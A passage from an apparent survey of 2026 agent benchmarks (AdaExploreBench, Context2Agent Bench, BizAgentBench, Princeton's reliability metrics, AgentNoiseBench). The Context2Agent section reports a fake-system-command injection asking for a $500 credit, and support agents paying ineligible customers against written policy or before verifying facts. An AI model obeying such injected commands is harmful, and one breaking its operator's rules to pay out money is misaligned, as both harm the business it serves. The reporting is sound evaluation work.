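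All 30 follow-up tasks come from about ten original tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how PolicyBank would handle a large set of rules with many unknown gaps, or rules that the company keeps revising. PolicyBank also depends on the developer's feedback being right. In the insurance example, the feedback teaches the agent to pay refunds that the written rule excludes. If the developer had misread the rule, PolicyBank would learn the mistake in the same way and apply it to every later customer.

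## AdaExploreBench: rules that change without notice

A customer-service agent in τ-bench can read its rules, even if the document has gaps. Other agents have to use trial and error to learn unwritten rules, such as which payments tend to be fraudulent, and these rules can change without warning.

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people cope when rules change without notice. The player has to work out from feedback whether to match cards by shape, colour or number, and the rule changes after a run of correct answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies this test to language models. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a more complex test in which agents can also run their own experiments.

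### Ninety-six decisions

Each of the benchmark's 256 episodes gives the agent a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. The agent decides 96 cases, in 12 batches of eight. Each case has values for eight fields, and the agent chooses one of four actions, ranging from the mildest intervention to the strongest. Only three of the fields affect which action is best, and the agent has to find out which three.

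Before each batch, the agent can probe the environment by inventing up to 16 cases. The environment returns the payoff of all four actions for each one. The agent then receives the real batch, chooses its actions and learns the payoff of each choice. Its goal is to maximize the total payoff from the real cases. Probing is optional and carries no penalty.

The hidden rule combines the three relevant fields in one of four ways:

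- **Additive.** The rule adds the fields up, so a high value in one can make up for a low value in another.
- **Conjunctive.** Every condition has to hold, so the weakest one determines the result.
- **Disjunctive.** One condition is enough, so the strongest one determines the result.
- **Lexicographic.** The rule checks the fields in a fixed order and stops at the first decisive one.

The agent knows these four families but not which one applies. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes within its family. One relevant field stops mattering and an irrelevant one takes its place. The effect of another field reverses, so high values call for a weaker response instead of a stronger one, or the other way round. The kind of response the agent must give stays the same, unlike in C³-Bench. In the main test, the change alters the best action for about half of the later cases, so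 an agent that mastered the old rule but never noticed the change would get about half of them wrong.

After each batch, the environment removes the cases and the agent's choices from the conversation. If they stayed, the agent could learn the rule from cases it receives anyway, and its score wouldn't show whether it can find evidence for itself. The payoffs remain, so a sudden drop can alert the agent to a change without revealing what changed. The agent's probes also remain, including those from before the change, and nothing marks them as out of date.

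### A fraud desk before and after a change

Suppose that an agent responds to each fraud alert at a bank with one of four actions. At first, the right action depends on the average of three fields: the amount, the distance from the customer's home and the number of failed PIN attempts. Each field runs from −1 to 1. The agent should let the payment through if the average is below −0.5, text the customer if it is between −0.5 and 0, hold the payment if it is between 0 and 0.5, and block the card if it is above 0.5.

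Then a gang starts copying cards and PINs in local shops. The thieves know the PIN, so failed attempts no longer matter, but the number of purchases in the past hour does. They also shop near the victim's home, so nearby payments are now more suspicious than distant ones.

| | Payment far from home | Payment near home |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Distance | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Failed PIN attempts | 0.6 | −0.6 |
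| Purchases in the past hour | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best action before the change | Block the card (0.7) | Text the customer (−0.3) |
| Best action after the change | Text the customer (−0.3) | Block the card (0.7) |

An agent that keeps to the old rule now blocks a holidaymaker's card and only sends a text when a thief is using the card. Its payoffs fall, but it can't tell why from the payoffs alone. The most direct check is to repeat an old probe with exactly the same values. If the payoffs are different, the rule has changed.

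The agent then has to vary one field at a time to find out how the rules have changed. It should discover that failed PIN attempts have no effect and that greater distance now calls for a weaker response. It also has to retest the number of recent purchases, which it had good reason to ignore before.

### Two measures

Calibrated accuracy gives partial credit for choices that are nearly as good as the best one. For each case, the scorer places the chosen action's payoff u on a scale from the worst action to the best:

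p = (u − u_worst) / (u_best − u_worst).

It then averages p over all cases and compares the result with b, the average that random choices would achieve:

CA = (p − b) / (1 − b).

Random choices score 0 on average, and always choosing the best action scores 100 per cent. In one factory case from the benchmark, the four actions give rewards of 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. If this were the only case, the first action would score 28 per cent, the second 100 and the last −66. An agent would need to know the rule from the start to score 100 per cent on a whole episode, so even an ideal learner would usually score less.

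Change recognition measures whether the agent can identify what changed. Wang and colleagues ask it which fields matter and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. They compare the two answers for three changes: the field that dropped out, the field that replaced it and the field that reversed. The score is twice the number of correctly reported changes, divided by the total number reported plus three. If the fraud agent identifies the replacement but misses that the effect of distance reversed, it reports two changes, both correct, and scores 4/5, or 80 per cent.

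This score also depends on how well the agent learnt the original rule. An agent that never learnt that failed PIN attempts mattered can't report that they stopped mattering, even if it notices at once that something has changed.

### Eight models

The results, from October 2026, are averages over all the episodes:

| Model | Calibrated accuracy (%) | Change recognition (%) | Different probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change |
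|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.25 | 63.68 | 88.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.87 | 47.56 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.87 | 44.52 | 113.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.73 | 25.93 | 42.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.10 | 9.96 | 22.8 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.59 | 10.34 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.31 | 13.80 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13 | 6.30 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The AdaExploreBench results don't include the strongest models. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are OpenAI's mid-priced and cheaper models, as Franzen (2026) explains in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The flagship, GPT-6 Astra, might do much better, since OpenAI reports that it scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents newer versions of Astra and Sol.

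Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change. In the first batch after it, their calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points. They had five to seven batches to adapt, but in the last two batches all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

The agents often didn't revise their understanding of the rule. In 36.3 per cent of episodes, they gave exactly the same answer about the relevant fields at the end as they had before the rule changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 12.1 per cent of episodes and GPT-6 Luna in 65.6 per cent.

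Reversals were harder to identify than replacements. Across all models, agents identified 33.5 per cent of the fields that dropped out or came in, but only 10.8 per cent of the reversals. In one factory episode, falling output on a production line called for a stronger response at first, but after the change, rising output did. GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in whether output was rising or falling. With rising output, the payoff was higher for authorising overtime and lower for reordering the work, a milder action, which was evidence of the reversal. But in its next case with sharply falling output, GPT-6 Sol chose the strongest action and received close to the lowest possible payoff. At the end of the episode, it named all three relevant fields correctly but still gave the old direction for output.

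### No change, more evidence or more probes

To find out what was holding the agents back, Wang and colleagues ran seven of the models, all except Gemini, under three other conditions. In one, the rule never changed. In another, it changed as usual but past cases stayed in view. In the third, the agent had to probe before every batch. The table gives calibrated accuracy:

| Model | Main test | No change | Past cases in view | Forced probing |
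|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| Average difference from main test | | +5.3 | +10.3 | −1.4 |

The paper's main text gives averages of +6.2, +9.4 and −2.0, which leave out Qwen3.5-9B.

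Removing the rule change helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B most. The weakest models gained almost nothing, because they hadn't learnt the first rule either. GPT-6 Sol's tiny gain is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that its score with the change was already close to the best it could do without one. But it must be one of the six models that lost points when the rule changed and never fully recovered, so it should have done noticeably better when the rule stayed the same.

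Keeping past cases in view raised the scores of six of the seven models, four of them by more than 15 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are better at using evidence than at finding it. However, the extra evidence didn't help the stronger models understand the change, as GPT-6 Sol's change recognition fell from 47.6 to 44.4 per cent and DeepSeek's from 44.5 to 43.7. The agents may partly have copied what had worked in similar recent cases, which can raise their scores even if they don't understand the rule.

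Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it could see past cases. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated an earlier probe after the rules changed. It probably relied on the past cases, many of which were out of date.

### Why more probes didn't help

Models that probed more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.92 across the eight models. The extra probes may not have raised their scores, since more capable models may do both. Forced probing, a more direct test, raised the average number of different probes per episode from 43 to 63 without improving the average score. GPT-6 Luna went from 23 to 68 probes and scored 2.8 points lower.

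A probe is useful only if the possible rules predict different results for it. If the fraud agent tries 16 large payments, all far from home and with many failed PIN attempts, it learns that it should block the card each time, but not which field is responsible. Wang and colleagues didn't directly measure how useful the probes were, but two other studies support this explanation.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested whether 12 models could discover a hidden category from examples. If the category is animals and the first examples are all vertebrates, a model may guess "vertebrates". Testing more vertebrates will always seem to confirm this, so the model has to try something like an insect to find its mistake. The more a model relied on confirming tests, the less often it succeeded (rank correlation −0.78).

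*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI systems a programming language with a partly wrong manual and let them run programs to discover the real rules, which never changed. All the attempts used almost the same number of tool calls, but Kimi K3 scored 5.7 per cent on one and 79.0 per cent on another. The median score was 67.4 per cent when the systems chose their own experiments, counting each system's best of three attempts, and 5.7 per cent when they had to use a preset random series.

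AdaExploreBench's instructions may also discourage agents from repeating an old probe, which is the clearest way to detect a change, because they tell agents to avoid redundant probes such as repeats of the same case. In episodes where a model repeated more of its old probes, it tended to recognise the change better, though the correlation was only 0.37. DeepSeek repeated more old probes than Gemini but recognised less of what had changed, so agents also differ in how well they interpret the results.

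### From a decision game to real tools

Probing is much easier in AdaExploreBench than in most real jobs. A bank can't block a customer's card just to see what happens, and even if it did, it wouldn't learn what a text message would have achieved. The benchmark may also be easier than real work because the agents' instructions say that the rule may change between batches and that a much worse batch could be a sign of this.

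In other respects, the benchmark is harsher than real use. A real agent can often consult a log of past cases, and having such a log helped most of the models tested. The changes can also defy common sense. When three people rated 40 of the episodes, all their ratings of the scenarios were positive, but only 77.5 per cent of their ratings of the reversals were. An agent may be slow to accept a new rule that treats rising output as a problem, but the same caution could prevent mistakes in a real factory.

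Ye's *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) is a closer parallel to work with tools. It gives the agent three groups of simulated scheduling tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and the working group changes without notice. Ye scores how consistently the agent calls the working group after each change, out of a maximum of 1. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14, but it still completed most tasks because it called tools from several groups at once. Telling it to reuse the last tool that worked and switch after a failure raised its score to 0.86. The same instruction raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 0.38 to 0.74, but barely helped two weaker models.

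That instruction works because a tool from the wrong group returns a failure message. In AdaExploreBench, the agent only receives a lower payoff, which could mean either that the rule has changed or that the agent never understood it properly. Simulated bus control poses a similar problem in *LongBusBench* (2026), where conditions change during the day without notice. When a language model received live feedback along with an outdated recommendation, waiting times were 22.8 per cent longer than with a system that learnt from the new conditions.

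An agent may cope better with changing rules if it regularly reviews its beliefs. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* reports that asking models to summarise their observations at regular intervals helped some of them relearn the rules after an unexpected change. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) go further by storing each belief as a testable rule, along with the evidence for it. The agent can use a rule only after it has held up in separate tests, and must stop using it if new results contradict it. In MiniGrid, a simple simulated world, this allowed agents to recover after unannounced changes. But EvoBelief's experiments use up some of the task's available actions, so the agent runs one only if the result could change what it does next.

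## Context2Agent Bench: company rules that change in the documents

The agents in AdaExploreBench had to infer a rule change from falling payoffs. Companies usually write new rules down, but the old page often stays online, a draft sits next to the final version, and an exception appears only in a staff chat. Somebody has to work out which version is current and update the customer-service agent. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, Warsi and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language model. This builder agent reads a company's documents and chats, writes a customer-service agent, and then updates it five times as the rules change.

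### One agent builds another

At each stage, the builder has up to 90 minutes and no access to the web. It receives the company's documents, a description of the support software and some example tickets. The finished support agent can't open the original documents, so the builder has to put everything the agent will need into the agent's own files.

Before each update, the researchers change the documents but don't provide a list of changes. In the airline environment, they also forbid the builder from comparing the documents with an earlier copy. A real developer would probably start with that comparison, so the test is harder than ordinary maintenance in this respect. Some builders looked for other clues. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, inspected file timestamps to the nanosecond to find pages that a script had edited.

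The benchmark has 668 tickets in three environments:

- **Redwood Inference** is a fictional technology company with a small set of documents. Its 290 tickets cover all six stages.
- **Skyway Air** is a fictional airline with more than 10,000 documents, including handbooks for 202 airports. It has 311 tickets, also over six stages.
- **Knowledge Perturbations** uses 67 Redwood tickets with five versions of the documents. One version is complete. The others split rules across pages, leave some out, add contradictory drafts or add irrelevant pages.

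Seven models acted as builders, and six of them built support agents for the airline. Each of those six made six agents with different designs. Four designs rewrite the documents as notes, instructions or linked facts, and two keep the originals. In all 15,571 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol ran the support agent and played the customer, so differences in the scores should come from what the builders wrote. A program checks the agent's actions and the final state of the support system.

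### A late flight and a missing meal

The same airline customer-service ticket appears at all six stages. A crew problem delayed the customer's flight by more than four hours, and their vegetarian meal wasn't on board. The agent should file the complaint under "service" and issue two travel credits, one as compensation for the delay and one as goodwill for the meal. The compensation credit is $150 at first and rises to $175 for requests handled from 15 August. The goodwill credit later rises from $50 to $60.

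| Stage | Rule change | Credits due | Passes with rewritten documents (of 24) | Passes with original documents (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First version | $150 + $50 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | None | $150 + $50 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | Compensation rises to $175 | $175 + $50 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | None | $175 + $50 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | Goodwill rises to $60 | $175 + $60 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | Compensation starts at three hours, not four | $175 + $60 | 11 | 4 |

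The rule changes had little effect on this ticket. After compensation rose, no agent paid the old $150 in 288 attempts at this ticket and one other. A planted page caused more errors. Dated 12 August and titled "Disruption Compensation - Phase 2", it promised $200 per passenger. One agent built by Claude Opus 5.5 searched the original documents through an index. At stage 3, it looked for the 15 August update but still paid $200. At stage 4, it paid $195 because it had added a meal allowance to the compensation.

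Another agent by the same builder searched rewritten notes instead and passed all six times, although its notes still contained four outdated versions of rules by the last stage. The researchers ran each combination of builder and design only once, so part of the difference between these two agents may be due to chance.

### Builder or agent?

When an agent fails one of the checks on a ticket, the researchers go through the possible causes in a fixed order and stop at the first that applies:

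1. A technical fault outside the agent caused the failure. They run the ticket again and don't count the fault.
2. The support agent doesn't start, or it exceeds the limit on text per model call. The builder is responsible.
3. A rule that the check depends on is missing from the agent's files. The builder is responsible.
4. The agent never learned a decisive fact from the customer. The agent is responsible.
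5. The agent crashed. The agent is responsible.
6. The agent had the rules and the facts but still produced the wrong result. The agent is responsible.

A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, decides whether the rules are in the files and whether the agent obtained the facts. For each rule it finds, the judge must copy a passage from the files, and a program rejects the finding if the passage isn't there word for word. This catches rules that the judge invents, but not rules that it overlooks. Devanathan and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts.

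The results for the two designs that keep the original documents give some reason for doubt. The judge almost never finds a rule missing when the agent reads the documents as ordinary files, but it attributes nearly half of the failed checks to missing rules when the documents are in a search index. The builders were told to keep the documents as they were, so either they left some out of the index or the judge failed to find rules that were in it.

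The researchers have released the tickets, the built agents and the conversations. Anyone could search the agents' indexes for the supposedly missing rules, or label a sample of failures by hand and compare the labels with the judge's. The pass rates don't depend on the judge. The released runs are also the best place to check them, because the paper's appendix of full results describes its tables but doesn't yet include them.

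The authors work in this business. Observe.AI, which hosts the data, sells AI agents for customer service, and New Measure built a benchmark of IT support tickets with Atomicwork. Neither company has a model among the builders, but both could benefit if customers conclude that support agents are hard to build and test.

### Having the rule and paying anyway

In all three environments, most failed checks occurred even though the agent's files contained the necessary rules. In about a third of the airline ticket failures, the agent lacked the rules. In another third, it had the rules but lacked customer facts, and in the rest it had both but still produced the wrong result. At Redwood, this last kind of failure was the most common. Agents guessed a value, closed the ticket early or passed it to a person when they should have asked a question.

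Having a rule in its files can do little to make an agent follow it. In one case, the airline Skyway pays compensation for a cancellation only if it gave less than 72 hours' notice. A customer who had five days' notice asks for compensation anyway and tells the agent to skip the usual steps. The agent paid in 27 of 36 attempts, always straight after the first message. It paid in 23 of the 31 attempts where it had the rule in its files, and in four of the five where it didn't. In one of the attempts where it refused, the agent had used a calculation tool to work out that the notice was 119 hours.

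The agents were much better at resisting an obvious attack. In another ticket, the customer asks about a fee and adds a fake system command to issue a $500 credit. None of the agents issued the credit in 144 attempts, even when the builder had left out the airline's rule against obeying such commands. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to recognise this kind of attack from its training, but seems to treat a polite customer who isn't entitled to money as someone it should help.

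Builders could have prevented some of these payments by putting checks into the tools. For Redwood, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a tool for disabling an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use the service. The tool works only if the person asking is listed as an administrator or security contact. Most of the airline's credit and refund tools had no such check.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also older than most of the models that built the agents. A newer model might apply the rules more reliably, and missing rules would then account for a larger share of the failures.

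### Original documents or rewritten notes

The six airline designs differ in how they store the rules and how the agent finds them. Some agents use a search index, which returns the passages that best match a query. Others use shell commands, which list files, search them for exact words and open them. The table shows the percentage of tickets passed, according to whether the rules behind the ticket were new, unchanged or changed:

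| Storage and search | New | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts, followed from one to the next | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Rewritten notes, shell commands | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Rewritten instructions, no search | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Original documents, shell commands | 56 | 52 | 45 |
| Rewritten notes, search index | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Original documents, search index | 47 | 41 | 34 |

Devanathan and colleagues compare changed rules with new ones. Agents with the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules, while agents with rewritten documents scored only 3 to 7 points lower. But every design also did worse on unchanged rules than on new ones, so the tickets probably differ in difficulty. Both designs with the original documents did seven points worse on changed rules than on unchanged ones, while the designs with rewritten documents ranged from five points worse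 to two points better. Rewriting still helps, probably because the builder replaces the old rule, whereas the original documents contain both versions.

The search method made a bigger difference overall. Shell commands raised the pass rate by 9 to 10 points over a search index, whether the agent searched notes or original documents. An index returns isolated passages, which may not include the heading that marks a page as a draft. With shell commands, the agent can check the heading before it relies on the page.

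Agents that use rewritten notes also cost less than half as much per ticket as agents that use the original documents, because they read less. These savings cover the extra cost of writing and updating the notes after about 80 tickets. GPT-6.1 Sol spent about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on each airline build, mostly because it linked to the original files instead of condensing them. But its agents then cost more than twice as much per ticket, which made the full run more expensive than Opus's.

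A few outdated rules did little harm, but many may have made agents fail more often. Agents with all the rules they needed passed about seven in ten airline tickets, but only about one in three when they also had six or more outdated versions. This is a correlation, and tickets whose rules have many old versions may also be harder for other reasons.

Some updates failed for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the rules. At Redwood's first update, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected documents by modification date and missed dozens of newly added pages. At the fourth update, the researchers limited how much text each model call could contain. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 tested their agents without the new limit, and the agents then exceeded it in use. Sonnet tested its agent with the limit, and the agent solved nearly every ticket at that stage.

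### Rules missing from the documents

Leaving rules out of the Redwood documents lowered the builders' pass rates by a median of 15 points. Splitting rules across pages lowered them much less, and adding contradictory drafts or irrelevant pages had almost no effect. But the contradictory pages were easy to reject because each had a date or a label such as "draft" or "archived". Real company documents often contradict each other without such signs.

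In one group of tickets, customers ask Redwood for an export of their audit log, a record of activity in their account. Under the complete documents, these requests go to one of three teams, depending on how the customer runs the software. In the incomplete version, the researchers removed this rule and listed the responsible team as "pending". The agent should therefore leave the team field unchanged or hand the ticket to a person.

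Only eight of 70 attempts passed. In 57, the agent sent the request to a team called Eng Platform, and in 17 of those it also told the customer that the platform team would handle it. The guess came from the builders, all seven of which had written a team for audit exports into their agents' files. Claude Opus 5.5 apparently took its answer from a list of contacts for urgent incidents. The agents that passed hadn't noticed the gap either. They had postponed choosing a team until they had more information from the customer.

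The judge nevertheless attributed every wrong team to the running agent, because there was no rule for the builder to miss. Some failures counted as the agent's are therefore the builder's, which weakens the finding that most failures arise while the agent is running.

A human developer would probably ask the company who is responsible, but builders in Context2Agent Bench have nobody to ask. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) is a similar test in which the builder delivers its work only once, but it includes a simulated client who knows some rules that are missing from the records and can settle conflicts between documents.

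### Paying before the correction

Each simulated customer behaves in one of 14 ways. For example, some are impatient, some reveal one fact at a time and some change their request halfway through. Agents passed 66 per cent of tickets with a plain, cooperative customer, but less than half that share when the customer gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message. Each ticket has only one kind of customer, so some of the difference could be because the tickets with corrections were harder.

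Paired tickets make a fairer comparison. In one pair, both customers open with the same complaint about a delayed flight. In the second ticket, only one of the two passengers on the booking flew, but the customer first says that both did, then corrects the number. The agents passed the first ticket 49 times but failed all 144 attempts at the second.

The agent issued a credit in 128 of the 141 attempts with a transcript. In 100 of those 128, it did so straight after the opening message, without first asking who flew. In almost every case, the conversation ended before the customer could correct the number. Corrections did much less harm in AGIBenchmark, the test by Zhu and colleagues.

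The second ticket is hard even for a careful agent. An agent that asks how many people flew and believes the answer still pays too much. It has to repeat the details and wait for the customer to confirm them before it pays. Many human clerks would skip that step for a small credit, but most of the agents here never even asked how many people flew.

### When an old rule still applies

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 tasks based on the procedures of a payments company. Most of the researchers work at Ant International, which is a payments company. The agent searches 789 documents itself, without a builder, and has to choose between current and historical rules that apply to different periods. The newest rule isn't always the right one. For example, an expired insurance policy may still cover an incident that happened while it was in force. A builder that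 replaces every old rule with the new one would do well in much of Context2Agent Bench but could fail here.

BizAgentBench also checks whether the agent obeyed the rules along the way. In one task, a customer's account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent immediately paid a $60 bill, emptying the account. A refund and an adjustment later brought the balance back above $20, so the run would have passed if only the end state were scored, but the benchmark fails it. Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0 per cent of the tasks under these stricter conditions, and GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3 per cent.

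Zhao and colleagues also tested what DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lacked when it failed. Its success rate rose from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent when they supplied the right documents, and to 70.0 per cent when the customer's opening message contained everything the customer knew. Finding the rule was only part of the problem, as it was for the Skyway agents. The second change also removed the simulated customer, so some of the larger gain may come from avoiding the customer's mistakes and the effects of a long conversation.

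## Whether stronger models are also more reliable

Newer models usually score higher on agent benchmarks, although GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o on WildToolBench. A higher score means fewer failures, but a company that relies on an agent also needs to know whether it fails on the same tasks each time, whether rewording a request causes new failures, and how much damage the failures do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured all three alongside accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their first results, published in February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version, presented at ICML, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

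### Two agents with the same average

Suppose that two agents each attempt the same ten refund cases five times:

| | Cases 1 to 6 | Cases 7 to 10 | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60 |
| Agent B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60 |

A company that uses agent A can work out what cases 7 to 10 have in common and send similar cases to a person. With agent B, any case may fail, including one it has solved before.

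Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency:

C = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task counts as 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and as 0 if it solves it half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04. Unlike pass^k, the measure gives full marks for failing every time, so it means little without the accuracy.

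The February version mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, even if the agent had solved it in four runs out of five. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction. The range of 30 to 75 per cent for outcome consistency in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper* predates this correction.

### Four dimensions of reliability

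The researchers took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is the average of outcome consistency, the similarity of the agent's actions from run to run, and the stability of its costs and running time.
- **Predictability** depends on how well the agent judges its own work. After each task, it states its confidence c, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of a wrong result scores 0.19 for that task.
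- **Robustness** is accuracy under a changed condition divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. It averages the results for tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Safety** is 1 minus the share of tasks with a rule violation times the average severity of those violations. GPT-4o judges both.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

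The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They planned five runs of each task, five rewordings of each instruction, and tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent. They set the temperature to zero where possible, but results still varied, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the servers' calculations.

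### What changed between generations

The table draws on four Princeton University pages: the *Provider* page for Google, the *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
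| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| **GAIA** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

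Consistency has improved little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 is less consistent than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents tend to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs on GAIA vary widely. Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

The differences in consistency on τ-bench come from very few tasks. The published figures for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 fit three runs per task, not five. On that basis, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results (solving a task in some runs but not others) on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. If GPT-5.2 had the same chance of solving every task, it would have had mixed results on about 19. All three models are therefore much closer to agent A than to agent B.

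Predictability has risen more, but part of the rise comes from higher accuracy. An agent that is always fully confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it appears more predictable as it solves more tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, but it would have scored 0.837 by stating 79.5 per cent confidence on every task, without distinguishing the tasks it solved from those it failed.

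A better test of self-knowledge takes one success and one failure and checks whether the agent was more confident about the success. GPT-5.2 passes this test for 57 per cent of pairs, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 passes it for 72 per cent, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That would help a company decide which cases to review, but the figure appears to rest on only 16 failed attempts. On GAIA, the ability to tell successes from failures has hardly improved across model generations and has declined in some recent models.

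Wrong answer keys can also make agents look overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability is 0.56 on the original airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 verified ones.

Robustness scores are high for nearly every model. Claude 3 Haiku has the highest in the table, probably because it already fails four tasks in five, so its accuracy has little room to fall. The models differ more in how well they handle reworded instructions than in how well they handle tool faults, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search.

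Progress is clearest in safety. The judge found violations in about 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 τ-bench attempts and in about five of GPT-5.5's. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. But the two scales are hard to compare, because even Claude 3 Haiku starts with a reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench. It is fairer to ask how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed:

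| | Fall in failure rate (%) | Fall in reliability shortfall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 50 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 37 | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 48 | 42 |

By this measure, reliability still lags, but only modestly on τ-bench. The GPT comparison may also reflect a change in reasoning settings, since GPT-5.2 was tested both with and without a medium reasoning setting and these figures are for the version without it.

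Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in principle that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, but they think agents working alone in high-stakes jobs would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. A straight line through their February results would reach perfect reliability within three years, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

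### Confusing users and faulty tools

High robustness scores may simply mean that the disturbances were mild. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cover only some of the changes an agent meets in real use. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the conditions harder by using a language model to alter what the agent reads, based on problems found in real conversation logs. Its "user noise" includes contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of topic, while its "tool noise" includes failed calls and incomplete, wrong or misleading results.

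The researchers tuned the altering model's instructions to cause as much trouble as possible for a strong reference agent, while keeping every task solvable. They then used the same instructions against 24 models, four times per task. Accuracy fell by 20.8 per cent on average. The published scores give these averages:

| Benchmark | No noise (%) | User noise (%) | Tool noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
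| τ²-bench | 64 | 56 | 42 |
| VitaBench, tasks from everyday applications | 41 | 33 | 32 |
| Questions that require several searches | 36 | not tested | 29 |

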